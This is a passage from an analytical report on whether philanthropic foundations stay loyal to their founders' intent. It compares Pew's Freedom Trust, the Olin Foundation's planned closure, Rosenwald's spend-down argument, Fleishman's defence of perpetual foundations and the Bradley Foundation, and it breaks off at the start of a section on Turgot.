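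The Freedom Trust and the other six Pew trusts still exist, with Glenmede as their trustee, and pay money each year to the new charity. Lucidodata's *J Howard Pew Freedom Trust*, which draws on tax filings, gives the Freedom Trust's assets in 2023 as $823.5 million. In the year to June 2025, Pew received $336.3 million from the trusts, of which $59.4 million was restricted money from the Freedom and Medical trusts. InfluenceWatch is wrong to say that the change "formally abolished" the Freedom Trust and its restrictions. Capital Research Center's *Why Pew Charitable Trusts Should Never Be Considered “Non-Partisan”* (2018) is also wrong to claim that the legal obligation to follow the original mission disappeared.

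The conversion can't explain the change in grants. Conservative groups had lost their funding at least ten years earlier, when the Freedom Trust was still a private foundation and its charter was fully in force.

Pew's accounts show how the charter's meaning has loosened. They describe the Freedom Trust's money as restricted to "purposes related to freedom, the American form of government, and religious faith". This covers the subjects in J. Howard's charter but leaves out what he wanted people to believe about them. A study of how states run elections would fit the description without warning anyone about bureaucracy, and a survey of churchgoing would fit it without encouraging belief in God. The accounts don't show which programs the trust's money paid for, so nobody outside Pew can tell from them how far its uses are from the original aims.

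### Pew's defense

Pew's leaders deny they have abandoned the founders. Rimel's fullest answer appears in Capital Research Center's *Pew Charitable Trusts CEO Rebecca Rimel Announces Retirement* (2019). She said the founders understood the work would have to change with society's needs, and that a "largely family board", including a third generation of descendants, kept the founders' intent in mind. She quoted Joseph N. Pew III, Joseph Jr.'s son, who estimated that 70 or 80 percent of the problems Pew worked on had not existed in the donors' lifetimes.

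Joseph III is a better witness than most because he joined the first board in 1948, served with J. Howard for more than 20 years and remained a board member until he died. He also took the founders' wishes seriously. When Rimel proposed a scholarship scheme for young biomedical scientists, the first program to carry the family's name, he was reluctant because the founders had wanted no recognition. The board approved it after she promised to protect the name.

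Pew can also point out that it still funds many of the original causes. Its biomedical program has supported six scientists who later won Nobel Prizes. Religion was still one of Pew's six program areas in 1999. Kindora's *The Pew Charitable Trusts* lists recent grants of $2.7 million to Project Home and $3.2 million to Benefits Data Trust, both in Philadelphia.

This is a good defense for six of the seven trusts. The Medical Trust's money still goes to medicine, and the other five have no restricted purpose. The two sisters' interests in health, soil and children fit the modern Pew at least as well as a free-market think tank. Joseph Jr. might well have hated the environmental campaigns, but he didn't forbid them.

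The need to respond to new problems is a poor defense for the Freedom Trust. Plastic in the oceans may be a new problem, but Americans were already arguing about free markets and the size of government in 1957, and they still are. Rimel has said of J. Howard that "we cannot divine" what he would have done today. That may be true, but the trustees did not have to guess, because his charter stated his aims. Ending grants to the groups that made his arguments was a departure from a written aim, and that counts as drift.

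The relatives' approval doesn't settle the matter either, because those on the board didn't necessarily share J. Howard's politics. Keeping family members in charge protects a founder's outlook only as long as they share it. Other relatives had no influence. Mabel's granddaughter Karen Myrin told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* in 1992 that nobody at Pew returned her calls when she sought a grant for a community Mabel had founded for disabled people.

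### Who could have enforced the charter?

The charter was legally binding, but it could be enforced only if somebody was able and willing to take the trustees to court. The critics of the Freedom Trust describe no such lawsuit. Wooster could write books about J. Howard's intentions, but a historian, or a reader who agrees with him, generally lacks standing, the legal right to sue.

Trustees are the first people responsible for following a charter. Here the trustee was Glenmede, which until 2004 also employed the staff who chose the grants, so it interpreted the same charter it had to follow.

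The state attorney general could have intervened. *Charitable Trusts And Organizations And The Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* explains that the office has the same rights as a charity named as a recipient in a trust document, including the right to be notified of any court proceeding. The office used these powers in a case that reached the state's supreme court in 2024, in which a foundation supporting the Virginia Military Institute wanted to end a permanent trust that a donor had set up for the institute's benefit. According to LexBlog's *In re Tr. B Under Agreement of Richard H. Wells*, the bank serving as trustee opposed the request and the attorney general sided with the bank. The trial court ruled for them.

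But an attorney general represents the public's interest in charity, which can differ from the donor's wishes. The board of Girard College, a Philadelphia boarding school, asked a court to let it close the residential program that its founder's will required. The attorney general generally supported the board, according to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2016), and much of the litigation was about who else could take part. In Pew's case, the attorney general approved the conversion to a public charity. Pablo Eisenberg, who criticized foundations from the left, complained in *Pew's Shift to Charity Status Goes Against What Is Best* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2003) that neither the state nor the IRS had seen any need to consult the public.

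Even a determined official would have struggled to enforce the terms of the Freedom Trust. A court can easily decide whether a grant from the Medical Trust paid for medicine, but to enforce J. Howard's charter, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the trustees weren't sufficiently opposed to bureaucracy. Few officials would want to bring that case, and the trustees could have answered that research on government also helps to preserve liberty.

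J. Howard could have made the charter easier to enforce by naming recipients. If he had promised Grove City College a fixed share of each year's income, the college would have had a reason to complain and the standing to do so. The military institute case shows the weakness of this method, since the named beneficiary's own foundation tried to undo the donor's arrangement. A recipient defends its income, and its own outlook may also change over 50 years.

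The wording did have some effect. More than half a century after J. Howard's death, Pew's accountants still separate out his money and record the subjects Pew may spend it on. But the charter couldn't make later trustees share his opinions, and nobody outside the boardroom was there to insist that they act as if they did. Wooster advised other donors to stop relying on charters and spend their fortunes while alive.

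## The Olin Foundation's decision to close, and how it was done

John Olin, an American manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, relied on his trustees rather than a charter to protect his foundation. He chose people who agreed with him and told them to spend all its money before they retired. He died in 1982, and the John M. Olin Foundation closed in 2005 after giving away close to $400 million, mainly to conservative scholars, magazines and policy institutes.

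Most of the evidence about his reasons comes from insiders. James Piereson, who ran the foundation's staff from 1985, explained the plan in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, which he wrote when the closing was about half done. John J. Miller, a National Review writer, published a history of the foundation. *A Gift of Freedom*, a critical review of that book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, notes that the foundation gave Miller a grant to research it.

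### From hospitals to free enterprise

Olin's father owned a gunpowder mill in Illinois, and the family business grew into a conglomerate that made chemicals, fertilizer and Winchester rifles. Olin set up the foundation in 1953. For its first 20 years he gave much as other rich businessmen did, to hospitals, museums, medical research, conservation and university libraries. According to the same critical review, the foundation also secretly passed CIA money to groups that promoted American ideas abroad.

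The usual account of Olin's change of direction begins at Cornell University in 1969, when armed students took over the student union and demanded a black studies program, among other changes. Olin, a Cornell graduate, was a trustee at the time. Piereson writes that the students had machine guns, while the philanthropy scholar Leslie Lenkowsky writes in *Money at Work*, his Washington Examiner review of Miller's book, that they carried rifles.

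Olin at first reacted fairly mildly, calling the demonstrations "ill-advised" and asking Cornell to raise its admissions requirements. In the spring of 1973, four years later, he told Frank O'Connell, an executive at his company, that his money should go toward defending American capitalism and limited government, which he credited for his wealth. By then Richard Nixon, whose reelection Olin had supported with $100,000, was embroiled in the Watergate scandal. Cornell clearly mattered to Olin, but accounts that attribute the change in his giving to a single protest leave out the years in between.

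The Ford Foundation was also both a rival and a model. In a podcast interview, Givers, Doers, & Thinkers' *James Piereson & the impact of conservative philanthropy* (2025), Piereson recalls that Ford was funding advocacy groups, university programs and public interest lawsuits, and that conservatives thought their own side needed the same. Earlier business donors had mostly paid for advertising and for economics lessons in schools to change popular opinion. Olin's staff believed that most Americans already shared their views, but that they needed people to argue for those views in influential places. About half of Olin's grants went to universities.

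### A board that would not need successors

In 1977 Olin made William Simon the foundation's president. Simon had been Treasury secretary under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and had become popular by touring the country attacking Washington and praising free markets. Piereson found him difficult, because he would hang up on anyone who didn't get straight to the point, but said he defended the staff in every public controversy. The other trustees were Olin's business associates, mostly about a generation younger than him. Olin instructed them all to spend the foundation's assets "over their working lifetimes", which he expected to mean about 25 years after his death.

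Accounts differ on whether Olin put this in writing. According to the Chronicle Review (2016), the foundation closed "as called for in its founder's will". But Sommerfeld (2001), in *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund*, reports that Olin never drafted a specific clause and instead told trustees and staff his wishes. Sommerfeld's account is more likely, because it matches that of Piereson, who had to carry out the instruction. When friends compared the closing to suicide, Piereson answered that the trustees had no choice, since their donor required it. If Olin only told them, they probably did have a legal choice, but they treated his wish as binding.

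Like J. Howard Pew, Olin depended on his trustees' loyalty. Pew needed each board to choose like-minded replacements forever, but Olin's plan required only that one group of people he knew stay loyal until they retired. The board added members after Olin's death, including Piereson, but Simon remained president until he died in 2000, and Piereson stayed until the foundation closed.

A time limit alone would not have saved Pew's Freedom Trust. Conservative groups had lost their Pew funding by 1993, 22 years after Pew's death, when a 25-year limit would still have had three years to run. Olin's choice of trustees therefore probably mattered at least as much as the deadline. Piereson gives the deadline more credit. In the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *James Piereson*, he said that because the foundation had a limited life, "there was really never any temptation to depart from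 the mission". He is not a neutral judge, but it makes sense that a board with an end date has less reason to hire specialists and look for new fields.

Other donors have tied a foundation's life to particular people. Lucille Markey, who inherited an oil fortune, left a medical research trust that had to close within 15 years so that three of her associates could spend the money. A biographer quoted in Wooster's *Should Foundations Live Forever?* (1998) explains that she didn't trust strangers "to dole out the millions". Simon likewise wanted his own foundation to stop making grants within his children's lifetimes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Sunsetting*.

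### Why Olin wanted it to close

Olin's best-documented reason was that he distrusted whoever would succeed his trustees. Piereson traces this distrust to Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation, which became public the year Simon took over. Olin concluded that if people with different principles could take control of a foundation while a member of the founder's family still sat on its board, they could certainly take control of his. He had also noticed other conservative donors' foundations becoming more liberal.

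An ideological donor has more reason to distrust his successors than a donor who pays for hospitals. If a hospital donor's successors lose interest in hospitals, they will probably spend the money on something he would have found harmless, but an ideological donor's successors might fund his opponents. If he thinks they are equally likely to fund his opponents or his allies, leaving them $100 million is worth nothing to him on average, and he would do better to spend it all on his allies now, even on second-rate projects.

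Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving* adds that Olin feared more government regulation after the Tax Reform Act of 1969. He had some grounds for this. Besides the proposed 40-year limit, Wooster describes an earlier Treasury suggestion that independent outsiders should be able to dissolve a foundation whose record didn't justify its survival. Spending the money first would leave Congress nothing to regulate. But this is the least certain of his reasons, since Piereson's account of the decision leaves it out. The fear also turned out to be exaggerated. Wooster wrote in 1998 that Congress had not substantially revised the law on foundations since 1969.

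Piereson writes that Olin also hoped to change contemporary thinking about economics and public policy, and saw little sense in a permanent foundation if the immediate problems went unsolved. This reason for closing would apply even if Olin had trusted his successors completely. It assumes that the contest over free enterprise would be decided within a generation or so, and money would therefore have more effect before then than after.

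Miller told Hartmann and Schmidt, who interviewed him 15 years after his book came out, that the Olin Foundation was "playing a long game" and cared more about the next generation's ideas than the next election. This fits its heavy spending on universities, where a grant to a law school may take ten years to influence a judge. Olin had less time than a foundation that plans to last forever, but it was not otherwise in a hurry.

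### Rosenwald's opposite argument

Olin took the 25-year period from Julius Rosenwald, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, who helped pay for more than 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. In April 1928 Rosenwald gave his foundation, the Julius Rosenwald Fund, another $2 million in Sears stock, bringing its assets to $20 million. He told the trustees to spend all of it within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, by his grandson Peter Ascoli, quotes him telling them that "coming generations can be relied upon to provide for their own needs".

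Rosenwald made the full argument in two magazine articles in 1929. He wrote that nobody can know what people will need in a hundred years, and that money tied to an old need becomes useless. One of his examples was a fund for travelers stranded in St. Louis on their way west, which its founder had set up with covered wagons in mind, before the railroad came. Rosenwald also trusted later generations to deal with their own problems. The JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929), a Jewish news agency's report on the first article, quotes his confidence that they would be "every bit as humane and enlightened, energetic and able, as we are".

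But he had less confidence in permanent institutions. He thought trustees grow cautious as they age, and care more about keeping a fund intact than about using it. As a trustee of the University of Chicago, he had found his colleagues reluctant to spend capital from a $43 million endowment, even to buy books. He argued that a fund that must spend everything within a generation has no time to become a bureaucracy.

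Olin and Rosenwald chose the same deadline for nearly opposite reasons, and they set up their boards differently as a result. Rosenwald wanted new people, so he limited trustees other than himself and Edwin Embree, the fund's president, to six consecutive years, while Olin wanted the same people to stay until they retired. Olin also gave his trustees a specific cause, whereas Rosenwald defined his fund's purpose as the "welfare of mankind" and told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that its officers could otherwise spend the money as they wished, as long as they spent it in time.

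Rosenwald's and Olin's arguments are also open to different objections. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote to Rosenwald that he wasn't sure future generations would be as generous. If Lowell was right, Rosenwald's case for closing is much weaker, but Olin's isn't, because Olin never assumed anyone would replace him. If a donor could reliably keep later trustees loyal, Olin's distrust would no longer be a reason to close, but Rosenwald would still object to saving money for needs nobody can foresee.

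Rosenwald died in 1932, and his trustees closed the fund in 1948, nine years early. Few donors copied him. Ascoli thinks most donors want a foundation to perpetuate their own or their family's name.

### How fast the money went

Olin left about half of his estate, some $50 million, to the foundation. In the podcast, Piereson remembered it as $60 or $70 million. The other half went to his widow, on condition that whatever remained at her death would go to the foundation. The first half arrived in late 1982, when the stock market was near its low, and by 1986 it had grown to about $105 million.

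At first the foundation gave away only $3 or $4 million a year, which was probably close to the legal minimum of 5 percent. Piereson looked at the assets when he took over and decided that a foundation planning to close could afford far more. He didn't announce the increase, so he could choose grantees without a flood of applications. By 1988 or 1989 the foundation was giving about $15 million a year, and The Texas Observer's *Funding the Right* (1991) gives a figure of $19.8 million for 1990. By 1993 the foundation had only about $40 million left. Another $100 million came in after Olin's widow died late that year. In October 2001 the foundation had about $80 million.

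| Date | Assets | Yearly grants | Payout rate | Grants at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $105 million | about $15 million, by 1989 | 14 percent | $5.3 million |
| 1993, before the second bequest | $40 million | about $20 million | 50 percent | $2 million |
| 1993, after the second bequest | $140 million | about $20 million | 14 percent | $7 million |
| October 2001 | $80 million | about $20 million | 25 percent | $4 million |

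Piereson describes the foundation's spending rate as roughly 20 percent, four times the legal minimum, but it varied widely because the grants stayed about the same while the assets rose and fell. In 1993 the foundation was about two years from running out of money. Its trustees could take that risk because they knew the foundation would later receive the widow's half of the estate.

The two sums for 1993 add up to $140 million, but Miller wrote in National Review in 2005 that the foundation never had more than $118 million. The second bequest may have arrived in stages, or Piereson may have rounded. With either figure, the foundation was giving far more than others of its size, since a perpetual foundation paying out 5 percent a year would need $400 million to give away $20 million. Philanthropy Daily likewise says that the Olin Foundation had the influence of one four or five times as large.

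### How much the stock market helped

The foundation received its first bequest at the start of a stock boom that lasted until 2000. Piereson says the foundation regularly earned 12 to 18 percent a year. The half of the estate that went to Olin's widow also roughly doubled before it reached the foundation.

Piereson's figures suggest that the foundation's investments earned enough to cover more than 60 percent of its grants from the end of 1993 to late 2001. It started that period with $140 million and ended it with $80 million. If it gave $20 million a year, it gave $160 million in all, so its investments must have earned about $100 million, ignoring running costs. If they had earned nothing, the money would have run out at the end of 2000.

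But the boom would have helped a perpetual foundation too. With the same starting sum and the same returns, about 10.6 percent a year, a foundation paying out 5 percent would have given away about $68 million by late 2001 and had about $215 million left. Olin's trustees gave away more than twice as much, which left them with a little over a third of that balance. A donor who cared only about the total would have preferred to wait, at least in a market like that one. Olin's decision makes sense if he was right that grants in the 1980s and 1990s would do more for his cause than later ones, or that strangers would have misused the $215 million.

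### Winding down

The trustees couldn't plan the foundation's closure while Olin's widow was alive, because they didn't know when the rest of the money would come. In December 1993, soon after her death, Piereson gave them a report, and they agreed to spend everything over the next 10 to 15 years. When Simon died in 2000, they brought the date forward to the end of 2005.

They also changed the investments. A perpetual foundation can hold mostly stocks because it can wait out a crash. As a foundation nears its end, its assets shrink while its commitments to grantees grow. If it has $80 million in stocks and has promised grantees $60 million, a 40 percent fall in the market leaves it with $48 million, and it must break some of those promises. The Olin Foundation first moved to a mix of stocks and bonds, and then, around the end of the boom, put everything into bonds. It gave up the chance of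 higher returns to be fairly sure of paying what it had promised. Rosenwald's fund had entered the Depression holding only Sears stock, which fell from $190 a share to $10, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*.

Grantees needed to be warned that the foundation would close, and they had to believe the warning. Piereson thought they would assume that a foundation could keep postponing its closing date. In 2001 he publicly announced that the foundation would make all its grant decisions within three years and pay out all the money within five. The decisions took slightly longer, since the board still had a final round of grants to approve in the fall of 2005, but the foundation closed that year.

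The foundation planned to drop organizations that got less than 5 percent of their budget from it, since they could probably manage alone, and to keep supporting those that depended on it more. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Closing the door* reports that the board raised its yearly support for the most vulnerable programs for three years. Piereson also planned larger final gifts to a handful of especially effective groups, to support them for three to five years after the foundation closed while they looked for other donors. Many of these gifts would probably require the recipient to raise money elsewhere too.

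The foundation would not give endowments, however, a policy that follows from Olin's distrust of successors. Endowing a university center would have created another perpetual fund, and people his trustees had never met would eventually have decided how to spend it. Giving the remaining money to another foundation, as some closing foundations do, would have had the same problem.

The decision to close also made the foundation less adventurous. A new program can take five or ten years to mature, so Piereson and his colleagues became reluctant to start any. This was a drawback for a donor who wanted to affect current debates, because the debates kept changing. The New York Sun's *A Farewell to Olin*, an editorial regretting the closure, listed terrorism, school vouchers and Social Security among the subjects on which a conservative donor could still be useful.

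Keeping staff was also difficult, since good employees have strong reason to leave an organization that will soon close. The foundation had always kept its staff small relative to the amount it gave away, and the board considered paying bonuses to a few key people who stayed until the end.

Piereson worried most about what he called "windfall" gifts, large grants that a foundation makes mainly to get rid of its money. Henry Pritchett, president of a Carnegie foundation, had raised the same objection to Rosenwald's plan in 1929. As Wooster recounts, Pritchett expected trustees with a deadline to start with small grants, find most of the money unspent near the end, and then have to give it away in huge amounts.

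The Olin Foundation mostly avoided this because it had been spending heavily since the late 1980s. In October 2001 it had $80 million and about four years left, so it could finish on time by continuing to give $20 million a year. Piereson still found it "a constant struggle" to keep choosing grants on their merits.

Some of the final grants had to continue after the foundation closed. Piereson considered setting up a trust with a small board that would meet once a year to release the money, although he admitted that this could be called just a way of extending the foundation's life. He also considered asking a community foundation, a public charity that manages money for many donors, to make the payments. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* confirms that the foundation closed in November 2005. Miller expected the last few checks to go out by 2008.

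## The case for foundations that last

As its closing date approached, the Olin Foundation found it harder to start programs and keep staff. Joel Fleishman thinks donors underestimate difficulties like these. He defended the Ford Foundation as part of a larger case for perpetual foundations in his 2017 book, *Putting Wealth to Work*. He had also worked at a closing foundation, as a senior executive at Atlantic Philanthropies from 1993 to 2003.

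Fleishman wrote the book out of "a sense of alarm" because he thought the very rich had been turning away from permanent foundations since the 1990s, according to *Fleishman Discusses State of Philanthropy, New Book*, from Duke's Sanford School. In a review of the book, *Disrupting defaults and upending moral hierarchies in discussions of philanthropic timeframes*, the historian Soskis (2018) finds that this claim relies mostly on impressions. Soskis cites a 2015 study of 341 family foundations, in which 19 percent of those formed between 2010 and 2014 planned to spend down, compared with 3 percent of those formed before 1970. But many older foundations with a closing date would have closed before the study, so these figures probably exaggerate the trend.

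### Slow problems

Fleishman argues mainly that most large social problems take longer than a lifetime to solve. The Philanthropist's *Book Review* (2019) describes his idea of a "chain of knowledge", in which each generation of staff learns what works from the one before. Experiments also take time. A foundation that pays for a new way of teaching children to read may wait five years for the results, and if they are disappointing, it needs to still exist to try something else.

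Fleishman also compares perpetual foundations to investment banks for charities, because they can finance new organizations in any decade. He borrows a phrase from Paul Ylvisaker, who made urban grants at the Ford Foundation and called this America's "passing gear", the extra power a car uses to overtake.

A deadline can also push a foundation to spend money faster than a field can use it. Tony Proscio, Fleishman's colleague at Duke, points out that many charities can't absorb a lot of cash quickly, and that more money can't quickly produce more highly trained people. If a field has 50 qualified researchers and new ones take six years to train, tripling its budget for three years will mostly pay for higher salaries and weaker projects. Wooster, writing in Philanthropy Daily, calls this the most forceful argument for perpetual foundations. He thinks it rules out only very short deadlines and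 recommends closing within 20 years of the donor's death. His example is the Whitaker Foundation, which funded bioengineering from 1991 until it closed in 2005. Fleishman agrees that Whitaker's large grants over a short period worked.

Soskis also cites the Aaron Diamond Foundation, which spent down during the AIDS epidemic, when few others were paying for research. Its money helped produce protease inhibitors, the drugs that made the disease survivable for many patients. He also notes that a slow problem doesn't necessarily need a long-lived funder, because new donors can take over, as Rosenwald expected them to. And a donor who starts young can have both a deadline and decades of experience, as with the Gates Foundation, which will be 45 years old when it closes.

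A former Atlantic employee, commenting on Soskis's review, said he joined in 2005 to work on aging and at first liked the idea of solving problems instead of "nibbling at the margins". He thought the deadline suited narrow goals, such as ending the death penalty for people under 18, but that on vaguer problems, changes of staff and direction wasted time that a closing foundation couldn't get back. He also thought the grants got worse toward the end because Atlantic had so much money to dispose of.

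This roughly matches Fleishman's own advice that donors who insist on closing should choose a focused problem they can solve in the time available. A donor who wants to change how a country thinks about markets or equality has chosen a broad problem that does not stay solved. The argument from slow problems is therefore fairly strong for ideological donors, provided their successors continue to agree with them.

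### Needs nobody foresaw

A foundation that has closed can't respond to an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Council on Foundations, a membership body for grantmakers, and other opponents of a higher payout rate argued that foundations would have had less to give if Congress had made them pay out more after the September 11 attacks or the 2008 recession. GrantStation's *Is It Time to Kill the Golden Goose?* reports the council's favorite example, the Jessie Ball duPont Fund, which started with $40 million in 1970, grew to $267 million, and now gives away $40 million every three to four years. American prices rose almost sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, so the fund hadn't grown after inflation, but it had kept its full value through 50 years of grants.

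*In Defense of the Forever Foundation* makes a similar point about the Ford Foundation, which gave nearly $10 billion after 2006 and still had about $16 billion. The article also raises the objection that a foundation has to invest for high returns to pay for grants forever, and some of those investments may do harm that its grants are meant to undo.

Sean Parker, the technology investor who co-founded Napster, thinks foundations come to treat their own survival as the goal. Buchanan (2017), in *On Perpetuity and Limited Life Foundations*, quotes Parker's complaint that most foundation executives care first about "preserving the resources and reputations of the institutions they run". Buchanan, who runs a center that advises foundations, sides with Fleishman and thinks neither perpetuity nor closing should be the default.

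Ideological donors face a further difficulty, because a charter broad enough to let trustees respond to a pandemic also lets them abandon the donor's cause. The Ford Foundation's charter covers almost any emergency, while J. Howard Pew's covers very few. A donor who wants both flexibility and loyalty has to rely on the people who will run the foundation.

### Is it graceless to distrust successors?

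Fleishman thinks donors should trust future trustees. He says donors who spend down mainly because they distrust their successors are almost "graceless", a word he takes from Andrew Carnegie, who saw no grace in gifts that rich men made only at death. Fleishman thinks it is nobler to leave money to future trustees, even if they spend it in ways the donor wouldn't have preferred. Carnegie later came to support permanent endowments. Henry Pritchett, who ran one of them, recalled that Carnegie expected them to go through dull periods but was confident that successive trustees would act wisely.

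Wooster objects that Carnegie came to regret the permanence of his gift. In 1912, a year after creating the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Carnegie tried to take back $10 million to start a British charity, and his adviser Elihu Root told him he couldn't. This shows that Carnegie hadn't understood how permanent his gift was. It is weaker evidence of whether he trusted later trustees, since he was still alive and wanted the money for a project of his own.

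Soskis has a better reply, that Fleishman trusts future trustees but apparently not future donors. The charge of gracelessness also overlooks Olin's worry about funding the other side. A pacifist isn't ungracious for refusing to leave money to people who might spend it on weapons.

Fleishman also argues that successors usually deserve trust, and names Sloan, Kresge, Hewlett, Packard and Kellogg among the foundations that have followed their donors' wishes. Wooster, who devotes 13,000 words of his book to Packard, disputes that example. But none of the five is known mainly for promoting a political creed, so even if Fleishman is right about all of them, they don't really test Olin's fear.

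### The Bradley Foundation

A better test is the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation in Milwaukee. The brothers founded Allen-Bradley, a maker of industrial controls, in 1903. Lynde died in 1942, and his widow and Harry completed the foundation he had been planning. Harry supported Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign and helped keep *National Review* alive, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Perpetuity at the Bradley, Weinberg, and Foellinger foundations*. He also backed the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-Communist group, according to InfluenceWatch. Harry died in 1965.

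The foundation was small until 1985, when the sale of the company raised its assets from $14 million to almost $300 million. That summer several directors toured the country's conservative foundations looking for a president. Rethinking Schools' *The Power And the Money* reports that they met Michael Joyce at the Olin Foundation and offered him the job at their first meeting.

Sixty-one years after Harry's death, the Bradley Foundation still promotes much of what he believed in. It says its mission is to "restore, strengthen, and protect the principles and institutions of American exceptionalism". Its *Strategic Plan 2023–2025* promised to defend free enterprise, free speech and parents' choice of schools, and to fight investment rules based on environmental and social goals. Harry never heard of those rules, but he would probably have opposed them.

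Bradley also offers some evidence for Fleishman's argument about slow problems. In 1986 it began supporting research on school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools. Wisconsin created a program for Milwaukee in 1990, and Bradley helped pay for its legal defense. Bradley then paid for private scholarships while the courts considered whether to include religious schools. The state's supreme court had allowed this by 1998, and in 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar program in Cleveland. By 2018 about 500,000 American students were using such programs. The effort took patience, but the main victories came within 16 years, so a foundation with Olin's 25-year limit could have won them too.

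### What changed at Bradley

The strongest challenge to Bradley's reputation for loyalty is *Bradley Foundation Has Become Less Local*, by the Milwaukee journalist Bruce Murphy (2024). Harry's wife, Peg, once said that Milwaukee and the company were "all he cared about". Murphy points out that before 1985 about 80 percent of the foundation's grants went to local groups and only 2.5 percent to public affairs of any kind. By 1990 public affairs received 60 percent. Wisconsin's share of grants fell from half in the first three years after the sale to 37 percent in 2001 and 27 percent in 2023. The Milwaukee School of Engineering, one of Harry's favorites, received nothing in the four years before Murphy wrote.

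In 2001 the board's chairman, Allen Taylor, promised Wisconsin's share would not fall further, though he admitted he couldn't control what happened after he left. Richard Graber, who became president in 2016, said in Milwaukee Magazine's *Bradley Foundation CEO Richard Graber Talks Education Reform* that the foundation had historically kept about 30 percent of its giving at home. That is roughly right for recent years, but not for the late 1980s.

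Murphy's percentages make the change look worse for Milwaukee than it was. The foundation gave at least 25 times as much each year after the sale as before, so even half of the new total was about 15 times what local groups had been getting. It would also have been hard to spend that much more on the same colleges and youth clubs. But Wisconsin's share kept falling for another 30 years, which the size of the fortune doesn't explain.

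Harry Bradley cared about both his city and his politics, and his successors have favored his politics. The Bradley Foundation is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every perpetual foundation moves left, but a weaker one to the broader claim that trustees eventually follow their own priorities. The foundation's stated principles, which Ballotpedia's *Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation* reprints, include returning power from national institutions to states and localities. That principle fits poorly with a board on which, by Murphy's count, six of 11 members lived outside Wisconsin.

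### How trustees have tried to prevent drift

Graber says Bradley has stayed loyal to its founders because it checks that new trustees and employees share the founders' philosophy and examines each grant request carefully. Since Joyce retired in 2001, both permanent presidents have come from the board, and both had held office in the Republican Party. The board's chairmen have included a president of *National Review*. Michael Grebe, Graber's predecessor, also credits good records of the brothers' giving. He says in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Staying the Course* that the mission statement is meant to express their intent.

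Other foundations have had to reconstruct what their donors wanted. The Foellinger Foundation in Fort Wayne, Indiana, stopped making grants from 2000 to 2002 so that its board could work this out from the speeches of Helene Foellinger, a newspaper publisher who died in 1987. New trustees now take a course on her views, work with an experienced mentor and sign a statement affirming her intent. The Weinberg Foundation, which helps poor people, formalized Harry Weinberg's wishes in 2005, 15 years after his death, while a nephew who had known him was still a trustee.

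Comparing Bradley with Pew suggests that a foundation's choice of people matters more than its documents or family seats on its board. Pew had the clearer written statement and kept relatives on its board, but it hired subject specialists, while Bradley hired committed conservatives. Bradley's politics stayed the same after Harry's grandson David Uihlein left the board in 2017, reportedly after the other trustees passed him over as chairman. Murphy suggests that Uihlein may have been too moderate for them.

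But a board that recruits from a political movement ties the foundation to that movement, which can change too. If most American conservatives gave up on free markets, the Bradley Foundation's future trustees might do the same and still believe they were following Harry Bradley's wishes. Signed statements do little to prevent this, because each generation of trustees decides what they mean.

Wooster names a different kind of exception, the Liberty Fund, which runs its own programs instead of making grants. In Philanthropy Daily, he attributes its loyalty to its very strict aims, since it does little except publish books and hold discussions about ideas. A donor who copies it gives up most of the flexibility that Fleishman values.

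A good test is harder to find on the left. Wooster knows of no perpetual foundation created by liberals and taken over by conservatives. The Ford Foundation has stayed broadly liberal since its trustees wrote its mission in 1950, so it could count as a success for their outlook, though not for Henry Ford's. But this reveals little about safeguards if the foundation faced little pressure to move right. Eamonn Butler, in the Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders*, cites the journalist John O'Sullivan's remark that institutions that aren't explicitly right-wing eventually become left-wing. Butler blames professional trustees and managers, who bring in the opinions of their own circles. He thinks a founder can slow this by naming ideological successors, but he still recommends a time limit.

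Those who favor closing can answer that Bradley has to stay lucky in its choice of trustees forever, a problem that Olin largely avoided by setting a deadline. If Bradley's board chooses badly once, the new majority picks the next trustees, and nobody is left to correct the mistake.

### When a change of purpose is an improvement

Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of Perpetuity, Part Two* treats the tendency of old foundations to outgrow their donors' views as a "strength in a rapidly changing society", whereas this report has so far assumed that drift is something to prevent. Some founders' views plainly needed outgrowing. An endowment in Huntingdonshire, England, was still paying for an annual lecture against witchcraft in the 1830s, when belief in witches had all but disappeared. It would have been more useful for the preacher to defy the founder and explain why people had once feared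 witches.

This argument is strongest when successors know facts that the donor didn't. If a donor wanted to cure a disease and his trustees drop a treatment that has failed, he would probably thank them. They haven't really drifted, because the aim is the same. The dispute is about cases where successors hold different values. They will think their own values are better, but so would trustees who had moved in the opposite direction. Many people who are glad that the Ford Foundation moved left would be alarmed if a liberal donor's foundation moved right by the same process.

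A modest donor might still give some weight to the chance that he is wrong. Suppose he thinks successors who oppose his views have a 30 percent chance of being right, and that $100 million spent on the wrong side does as much harm as $100 million spent on the right side does good. He should then expect $100 million in their hands to do $40 million worth of harm, not $100 million. But he should also expect the same sum in his own hands to do only $40 million worth of good. He should still prefer to spend the money himself unless he thinks his opponents are more likely to be right than he is.

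Wooster denies that later trustees are entitled to make this judgment. He faults the Carnegie Corporation for not supporting Andrew Carnegie's ideas, whatever the merits of the ideas it supports now. People with better ideas can look for donors who share them. This is a good answer where the donor stated his purpose, but a weaker one where he left the choice to his trustees, as the Fords did.

### Turgot and Mill on the rights of the dead

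Fleishman and Wooster assume that a founder may set money aside for purposes he chooses. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a French economist who later ran the royal finances, denied that this right could last indefinitely. In *Foundation*, his 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*, he argued that founders rarely understand the problems they want to solve. His example was asylums for repentant prostitutes, which required applicants to prove that they had led a debauched life.

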